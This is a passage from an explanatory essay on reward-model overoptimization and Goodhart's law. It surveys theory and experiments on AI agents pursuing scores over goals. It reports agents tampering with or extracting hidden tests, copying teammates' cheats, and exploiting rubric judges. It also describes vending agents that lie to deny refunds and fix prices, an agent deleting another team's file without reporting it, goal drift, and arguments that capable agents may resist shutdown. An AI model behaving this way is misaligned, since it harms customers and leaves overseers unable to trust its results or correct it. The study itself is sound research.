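Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. It grows slowly, from 1.2 for the best of ten answers to 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The constant α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

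Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers did not make the problem worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

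Independent normal errors cannot explain why the gold score falls, since they only make it rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any that the proxy saw in training. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Heavy-tailed errors are another possible explanation, so Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two other reward models on tens of thousands of texts. Most of their evidence pointed to light tails. They therefore suspect that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiment depended on the true reward, though the models in that experiment may have had heavier tails.

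If unfamiliar answers cause the disappointment, an agent can discount their scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this by training a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. Like shrinkage, this lowers the least reliable scores most. As n increased, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse, while the version with the penalty kept improving.

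Researchers disagree about whether developers can know when to stop optimising. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes conditions under which the true reward changes direction at most once, which makes the peak easy to search for. Gao and colleagues could also predict a decline from smaller searches. But both approaches need some measure of the true reward. Developers can pay people to judge a sample of answers, but this method doesn't work for a decision such as which company to buy, because the buyer cannot try out a hundred companies first.

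### What limited preference data allows

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have now proved a limit on how much any method can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. If the agent has M comparisons and its choices may differ from the original model's by at most K, its average gain Δ over the original model satisfies

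Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the square of Gao and colleagues' d, or the average of that square across prompts. The proof bounds the gain in two ways:

- *Limited search.* A method that stays within K of a model that knows nothing about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information.
- *Limited data.* M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The agent knows nothing about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal values is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

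Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order, even if some comparisons are judged incorrectly. Extra data therefore helps, but very slowly. If 1% of answers are relevant, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling from about 3.3σ to 4.5σ. In best-of-n search, the number of answers worth comparing also grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

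The theorem explains why gains level off, but it doesn't show that the true reward must then fall. An agent that estimated rewards correctly from its data would neither gain nor lose by searching further. The true reward falls in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the proxies give confident but wrong scores to answers for which they have little data.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found the best gold score each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so that experiment can't clearly distinguish it from √(ln M). For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better than ln M. The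 fit was slightly worse when about a third of the labels were wrong.

For the business buyer, the model roughly estimates that 40 answers have a ceiling of about 3.0 standard deviations above the average if every company is relevant, while the best of 10,000 companies is about 3.9 above it. But the model assumes that an answer about one company reveals nothing about any other. An additive score avoids this limit by assuming that an hour of the owner's time matters equally in every company, so the 40 answers apply to all 10,000. If that assumption is wrong, more questions of the same kind won't reveal it.

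## When does optimising an incomplete objective do harm?

The objective had no criterion for dependence on a single customer, so better data or shrinkage would not have stopped the agent from recommending the laundry. Any objective for buying a company leaves something out, and many omissions are harmless. They become dangerous mainly when the agent can score higher by sacrificing what was left out.

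### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks out errors | The company with the highest reported earnings had a lucky year |
| Extremal | A pattern among ordinary options breaks down at extreme scores | Fairly flat revenue suggests loyal customers, but perfectly flat revenue suggests a single contract |
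| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change what used to go with it | Companies with a manager need less of the owner's time, so the agent suggests giving a clerk the title, and the owner works as much as before |
| Adversarial | Other people adjust the measure to suit themselves | Sellers learn that agents look for a manager and appoint a relative |

Regressional Goodhart occurs when scores are noisy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats it as the easiest variant to deal with, because an agent can correct for noise with Bayes' rule. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because only a powerful search reaches the region where the proxy stops working.

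### When everything draws on the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective is certain to do harm. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The person gives an agent a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy's value.

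If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to improve something in the proxy, and score higher.

This may still leave the person better off, if the gains are large enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove, in a second theorem, that optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if the model meets a condition called *compactness*, which roughly means that any large enough move away from the current state is either infeasible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns can ensure this, because each further gain on one attribute is then worth less and less compared with what the person gives up for it.

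Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best result is five of each, for a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement will end up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell below where it started, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

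An agent that runs a company for its owner fits this model well, since it can cut maintenance to raise this year's profit. An agent that only searches listings can't make one attribute of a company worse to improve another, but prices may have a similar effect. If other buyers pay extra for every good quality, a company that does very well on the written criteria and still costs less than $1 million is probably poor on something else. The laundry may have been affordable because the seller knew when the contract would end.

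In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), the philosopher Sven Neth identifies two weaknesses in the compactness condition. First, it doesn't determine whether optimising a proxy will do harm. Suppose utility is x + y, neither x nor y can fall below zero, and resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximises x alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both started at 2, even though compactness holds in both cases. The person is safe in the second case because y can't fall below zero. Second, compactness excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get, although proxies can do harm under those functions too.

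Neth suggests a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Full optimisation pushes omitted features to their minimum, so it must then leave the person worse off. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it gives users a practical test. For example, the owner of a laundry could ask whether any profit would make up for having no maintenance at all. Both papers describe only where optimisation ends, so neither can be used to predict how soon the harm begins.

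### What an omission costs

A small example shows how much worse it is to omit a criterion than to get its weight slightly wrong. Suppose the buyer now owns a company, and an agent divides its annual budget between maintenance and finding new customers. If f₁ and f₂ are the shares of the budget, the owner's utility is

U = w₁ ln f₁ + w₂ ln f₂,

where the weights add up to 1. With logarithms, the best share for each item equals its weight. An agent that has estimated the weights as ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ will therefore spend those shares, and the owner loses

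w₁ ln(w₁/ŵ₁) + w₂ ln(w₂/ŵ₂).

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another. The table shows the loss when the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The last column gives the budget cut that would cause the owner the same loss if the agent had the right weights.

| Agent's weights | Loss of utility | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
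| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 1 and 0 | Unlimited | 100% |

When errors in the weights are small, the loss grows with the square of the error, so a slightly wrong weight does almost no harm. Leaving out the maintenance criterion altogether is as bad as having no budget. An agent that can ask only a few questions should therefore look for missing criteria before it refines the weights it already has.

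Omitting an item from the objective does the most harm when nothing else can make up for it. The unlimited loss here depends on the logarithm, which makes both items essential. If the owner's utility used square roots instead, ignoring maintenance would reduce it as much as losing half the budget. If it added the two shares with equal weights, ignoring maintenance would not reduce it at all.

Most agents built on language models would not ignore maintenance completely, because they have some idea of what owners want beyond the stated score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this. Their agent divides its effort as if each aspect of quality had the weight

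λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here wᵢ is the true weight, rᵢ is the weight in the evaluation, and λ is how much the score drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort than it should into aspects that the evaluation misses, and usually puts in less. In the example above, with maintenance missing and r₁ = 0.5 for new customers, the owner loses the equivalent of 6% of the budget when λ is 0.5 and 43% when λ is 0.9. A little common sense about what the owner left out therefore prevents the worst result, but training an agent harder on its score could remove that protection.

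Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. If every pair does, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects of quality and 20 tools create at least 210. Evaluators who can check two aspects per tool would cover at most 36% of them with 10 tools and 19% with 20. But this calculation treats all aspects as equally important and leaves out how much one check of the final result can cover. A buyer who visits the company and talks to its customers would discover many mistakes at once, whichever tools caused them.

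### Can a proxy be completely safe?

It would be reassuring to have a proxy that no amount of optimisation could turn against the user. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′),

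where J is the expected true reward and Ĵ is the expected proxy reward.

Some omissions pass this test. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because an option that earns more reward never leaves fewer rooms clean than one that earns less. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone would earn more reward than cleaning both other rooms.

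Unequal values make the test harder to pass. If the rooms are worth 5, 4.5 and 1 and the proxy leaves out the last, it ranks the first room above the second. But the owner would prefer the second and third together, worth 5.5, to the first alone. For this robot, an omission is safe only if the omitted rooms are worth no more in total than the smallest difference between two proxy scores.

Many agents can vary their behaviour in arbitrarily small steps. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any policy, including ones that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good.

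For example, suppose the proxy ranks the same companies best and worst as the buyer does. Company C is as good to the buyer as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best company and a 40% chance of the worst, but the proxy scores C the same as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst. A gamble with a 65% chance of the best and a 35% chance of the worst is then better than C for the buyer but scores lower on the proxy. The proxy can avoid such conflicts only if its percentage matches the buyer's for every company. Considering only policies that are nearly the best doesn't help, because the same conflicts arise among them.

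Few buyers would choose a company by lottery, but an investor who divides money between funds has a similarly continuous range of choices. An agent that must pick one company from a fixed list is in a better position. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition to exclude some very simple cases. With only two companies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them either matches the buyer's ranking or reverses it.

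The theorem doesn't make a safe proxy easy to find. For example, a score of 1 for the best company and 0 for all the others is unhackable, but writing it requires already knowing which company is best, which makes the search unnecessary.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if it conflicts with the true objective only over behaviour the agent would never discover, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. In earlier experiments they cite, optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that a proxy is safe to optimise, but it doesn't show how often a reasonable proxy will fail. Skalse and colleagues advise using a learned reward to train an agent in a controlled setting, then checking the agent's behaviour before deploying it.

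### How much would a very capable agent need to know?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information a designer would have to put into an objective to make it safe. In the paper's model, the objective scores only outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly what each policy would lead to and picks the policy with the highest expected score.

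Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's performance with two baselines. An agent that acts without any information usually achieves little but also does little damage. An agent that expertly pursues an arbitrary goal does much worse, because it can rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these baselines.

In one example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted, but a very capable one could loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the software still passed. The score would improve while the risk of a major blackout grew.

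The main theorem gives a minimum for the information the proxy must contain about the true reward. In a simplified version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, a share q of outcomes is safe, and the designer wants a safe outcome with probability at least v. The agent can bring about any particular outcome with average probability a. The proxy must then contain at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))] bits.

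The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because the agent probably can't reach any particular safe outcome, so the designer has to identify many. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach any given outcome, and the designer accepts a 50% chance of a safe result, the designer must supply at least about four million bits. A person's choice between two options provides at most one bit, so this would take at least about four million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

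These numbers depend heavily on the theorem's independence assumption, which is that knowing one outcome is safe gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that grouping won't help much if the outcomes in a group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. But some groups almost always contain a reachable outcome. If the buyer could describe one broad group of acceptable companies, and at least one of them was nearly always for sale, *a* would be close to 1. The minimum in the example would then fall from four million bits to about four.

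The theorem also applies only to objectives based on outcomes, so it does not cover training an agent to imitate what a careful person would do. Imitation may, however, prevent the agent from finding anything the person would not have thought of. The buyer's agent has a further safeguard if it can only recommend companies, because its worst possible recommendation is the worst company on the list.

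Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Here the agent maximises

λ × (expected proxy score) − (distance from a harmless baseline),

where the baseline is a random choice among the best policies available to someone with no information. The number λ sets the optimisation pressure. For any amount of information, however small, there is some proxy and some λ that make the agent do better than the baseline. The only requirement is that the baseline policies sometimes differ in how good they really are. A crude objective can therefore be useful to an agent that doesn't optimise it too hard. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right λ, and a designer who set it too high could still cause a catastrophe.

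### A limit in advance, or a decision to stop

Maier and colleagues argue for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI in advance because a trained model does not do exactly what its developers intend. Developers cannot fully express their intentions in an objective, and training never produces a model that satisfies the objective perfectly, since models, data and computing power are all limited.

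If very large errors are common enough, these gaps can lead to what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is harmful, not just useless. Maier and colleagues consider this a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since its objectives leave so much unconstrained. They add that a capable agent may resist correction, because being switched off would stop it from scoring well. If developers discovered the point where optimisation becomes harmful by passing it, they might be unable to go back. The proposed remedies are to stop training early, with a safety margin, or to restrict the model's capacity.

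The weakest step is the claim about the default. If nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure how the errors are distributed, but that ignorance is not evidence that large errors are common. A complicated goal allows larger errors, but it may also allow some exceptionally good results, which would make very high scores more believable. The case for a limit is stronger if it rests on the risk of irreversible mistakes, because even a modest chance of them may justify giving up some performance.

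Neth also opposes maximising a fixed proxy, but argues from competition for resources, so the argument doesn't depend on how errors are distributed. Neth argues that a utility function that includes everything of value is too complicated to write down, and that a simpler one will eventually do harm if the omitted features matter enough. Neth presents this as a dilemma for anyone applying decision theory, whether in AI, cost-benefit analysis or effective altruism. Requiring an agent's preferences to be consistent doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can consistently pursue a terrible goal.

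Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose one way to avoid this harm. At each step, the person gives the agent a new proxy containing the attributes that currently matter most and least for the resources they use, while the agent holds everything else constant. In their model, this eventually reaches the best possible state. Neth objects that the person would need to be able to measure every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't.

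Neth finds a simpler approach, "chill optimization", more plausible. People optimise the best proxy they have, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop to revise the proxy if they get worse. They only need to notice the direction of change, not measure how good things are. Neth acknowledges that this approach can still be difficult, because the harm may appear late, something other than the agent may have caused it, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

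The two positions are compatible, since Neth does not object to limiting optimisation. They differ on whether people can wait for signs of harm before they stop optimising. That depends on whether the decline is visible, whether the damage can still be reversed by then, and whether the agent will let people stop it. Watching for harm is enough only if all three conditions hold, in which case a limit set in advance gives up useful gains for little benefit.

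An owner whose agent neglects maintenance will probably notice the breakdowns and can change the budget next month. Someone buying a company makes a single decision and can't correct it in small steps. By the time the hospital contract ends, the buyer already owns the laundry, so any limit on how far the agent relies on its score has to apply before the purchase.

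## Do current AI agents pursue the score instead of the goal?

The theory of incomplete objectives explains how an agent can harm its user while its score rises, but not how often agents built on language models do so. Experiments since 2025 give some idea. They have found three behaviours that can look alike to a user but have different causes:

- *Exploiting the scorer.* The agent gets a high score without doing the work that the score is supposed to measure. If a spreadsheet ranks companies for the buyer, the agent might change a formula in it.
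- *Following an instruction too literally.* The agent does what the user asked, at the expense of something the user took for granted. An owner asks for more profit, and the agent stops paying refunds.
- *Drifting from the goal.* The agent starts with the right objective and later pursues another. After 300 listings, it might favour high earnings and forget that the buyer wanted free time.

### Agents that tamper with their tests

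In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a small set of open-ended AI research tasks. It had cheated in under 1% of runs on HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks. The model could see how its work would be scored on RE-Bench but generally not on HCAST, and METR thought this explained the difference. It probably explains much of it, but the two sets also contain different kinds of work, so the comparison wasn't controlled.

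Asking the model not to cheat did not help much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that the model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when the prompt also asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found cheating in all ten of o3's runs on one task. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction with more detail about the situation cut the number to three in ten.

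Hiding the scorer may not be enough with stronger models. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The cheating also made it hard to measure the model's capability. METR usually measures this by the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model succeeds at half the time. Counting every cheat as a failure gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Counting the cheats as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is longer than METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust.

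For the current generation of models, the broadest comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

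| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

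According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. This definition covers more than exploiting the scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent really had freed the space, so the problem was how it did so rather than a faked result. A user therefore can't tell from an overall rate of 8% which kind of failure to expect.

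All such rates also depend on how much of the cheating is detected. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to monitor each agent's reasoning and actions. It checked this monitor against cases that people had identified by hand, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, used a tool to search old test records for cheating. People confirmed each successful case it reports, but NIST also warns that the tool may have missed others. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes detection reliable, but only for the shortcuts the researcher planted.

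### Cheating in teams

A large search may use many agents that share their work, so one agent's method of cheating can spread to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. Some of these agents may have taken the instruction literally, since it made the tests the official standard.

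The later experiments are harder to explain that way. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Cheating also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

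If one of the buyer's search agents discovers that the scoring program never checks a claim about the manager, rejecting that agent's report may not be enough. The other agents should not see the report at all.

### Models that learn to please a judge

An agent that tampers with a test exploits the scorer for its current task. A model can also learn to exploit a scorer during training. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. For questions with no single right answer, developers often have an LLM judge mark each answer against a rubric. Gao and colleagues found that optimising hard for a reward model's score eventually made answers worse. The same can happen with rubrics, even though they spell out what counts as a good answer.

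Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model on medical and science questions. The judge in some runs was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly inaccurate, and in others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which is much better at applying a rubric. A panel of three stronger models from different companies, which played no part in the training, then marked the answers again.

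With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often the whole panel rejected criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. With the weak judge, this rejection rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The difference also appeared on a separate medical benchmark, where the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

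The judges made the same kinds of mistakes throughout. In 36% of the 53,447 cases where they wrongly gave credit, the answer met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had implied or left out. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. A judge scoring companies for our buyer could easily make such mistakes, for instance by giving any company with a manager full marks for "has a manager who will stay after the sale".

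Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that a better judge would not have fixed. They asked the panel of three models to compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

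The probable reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. During training, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, each set-up had only one training run, and the final judges were also language models. But the finding that the judges preferred the original answers without the rubric is hard to dismiss, since nothing else about the comparison changed.

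Mahmoud and colleagues cite a similar concern in work on training AI "co-scientists", where a model's gains under its own grading may disappear when a stronger evaluator grades it. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives cases in which a language model wrote a rubric that omitted an essential criterion, so a poor answer earned full marks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares a training judge with a stronger one, and finds that models learn to score higher with the training judge without writing better answers. Removing a random part of the rubric at each training step raised the stronger judge's scores, but by at most 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

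In these experiments, nobody knew in advance which quirks the judge had. Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately added one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their judge gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise in the answer, and they recorded the judge's score with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. The table shows how some of the trained models did on separate benchmarks.

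| Training | Instruction-following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Judge without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Training with the self-praise bonus made the model worse than it was before training. Models began to exploit a bonus anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature had accompanied good answers from the start, because training then encouraged both together. In the two settings where nothing went wrong, the rewarded feature was probably too rare for the model to learn to exploit it. A flaw in a judge can therefore stay harmless for a long time and then become serious with more training.

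Developers have also seen this outside controlled experiments. OpenAI reported, according to MIRI's overview, that a reward model gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures, and OpenAI used their answers to train further models, several of which mentioned goblins excessively.

### Running a business for profit

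Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a study in which agents misbehaved without any fault in the scorer. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI in business settings. They had 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, each run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. They instructed the agents to maximise profit, neither encouraging them to break rules nor telling them not to.

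Each agent began with $500 and a few snacks and drinks. It had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and answer complaints. The agents were often good at this, and Soltes compared the best to top MBA students at negotiation and valuation. But some agents working alone refused refunds by claiming that a defect was normal variation in the product, or by inventing a company policy against returns.

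In other runs, four agents competed in one market and could email each other. Some agreed to fix prices. Three formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which fell apart when one member caught another selling below the agreed price. Soltes concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they had understood the instruction and acted deliberately to pursue it.

The simulation also charged agents $2 a day and a fee for every word they processed, so thinking reduced their profit. In their reasoning records, the agents went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without reading them. An agent that pays to read could save money by skimming the lease on our buyer's laundry.

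An owner who asks an employee to maximise profit relies on the employee to assume "honestly and within the law". Profit is a poor objective for an agent that doesn't make this assumption, because refusing a refund raises profit and the customer's loss isn't subtracted. Lost goodwill or a fine for price-fixing might eventually lower profit, but there is little time for that in a single simulated year. The study doesn't show what the agents would have done if the instruction had forbidden lying and collusion. Some of the misconduct might be easy to prevent this way, but the owner would still have to think of each thing to forbid.

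Stronger models may also pursue profit more effectively without being more honest. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in a competitive version of Andon Labs' simulation, with an average final balance of $11,182, while fabricating bids from suppliers. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) says that its agents in actual businesses regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none made a meaningful profit even with regular help from staff. Those agents were older and dealt with real people, so it is unclear which difference mattered more.

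### Losing the goal over a long task

In goal drift, an agent moves away from its owner's stated goal, whereas a vending agent that refuses refunds is still pursuing it. Researchers led by Arike demonstrated goal drift in 2025 with a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions gave it one goal, such as profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it towards another, such as lower emissions. Several models drifted, and the researchers thought this was mainly because the models continued the pattern of their earlier actions.

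Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Their drift score is

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that work against it) / total budget.

A score of 0 means all the money serves the goal, and 1 means all of it works against the goal. Over 30 rounds of trading under pressure, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted away from 0, while every newer model stayed at or very near it.

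The newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the same direction. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

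In another version, the agent first had to minimise emissions as a step towards profit, then switch to profit by itself. GPT-4o-mini handled the switch badly, and newer models took over ten rounds later. After the longer emissions phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to a score of 0 within ten rounds. The others generally put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old green ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. It might also be a narrow reading of the instructions, and a clearer prompt helped GPT-5-mini a great deal in a related test.

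A buyer could meet the same problem without any outside pressure. Suppose a cheap model has spent a week shortlisting companies and has gradually come to favour restaurants. A better model that inherits its notes may keep favouring restaurants, even though it would not have done so without them. Giving the better model only the buyer's original request would be safer. It is uncertain how often this happens in practice, because Menon and colleagues used ten runs per test, and a similar experiment on ranking hospital patients suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

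*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work for long periods, discusses another possible cause. Agents with a long history compress it to save space, and the compression can silently erase information they need to keep to their goal. A summary could leave out the buyer's 30-hour limit. The survey distinguishes drift from ordinary breakdown. In the vending simulation, for example, every model had some runs in which it lost track of its business and rarely recovered, whether or not its memory was nearly full. These runs are breakdowns rather than drift because the agent was no longer pursuing any goal.

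### Are the tests artificial, and are newer models better?

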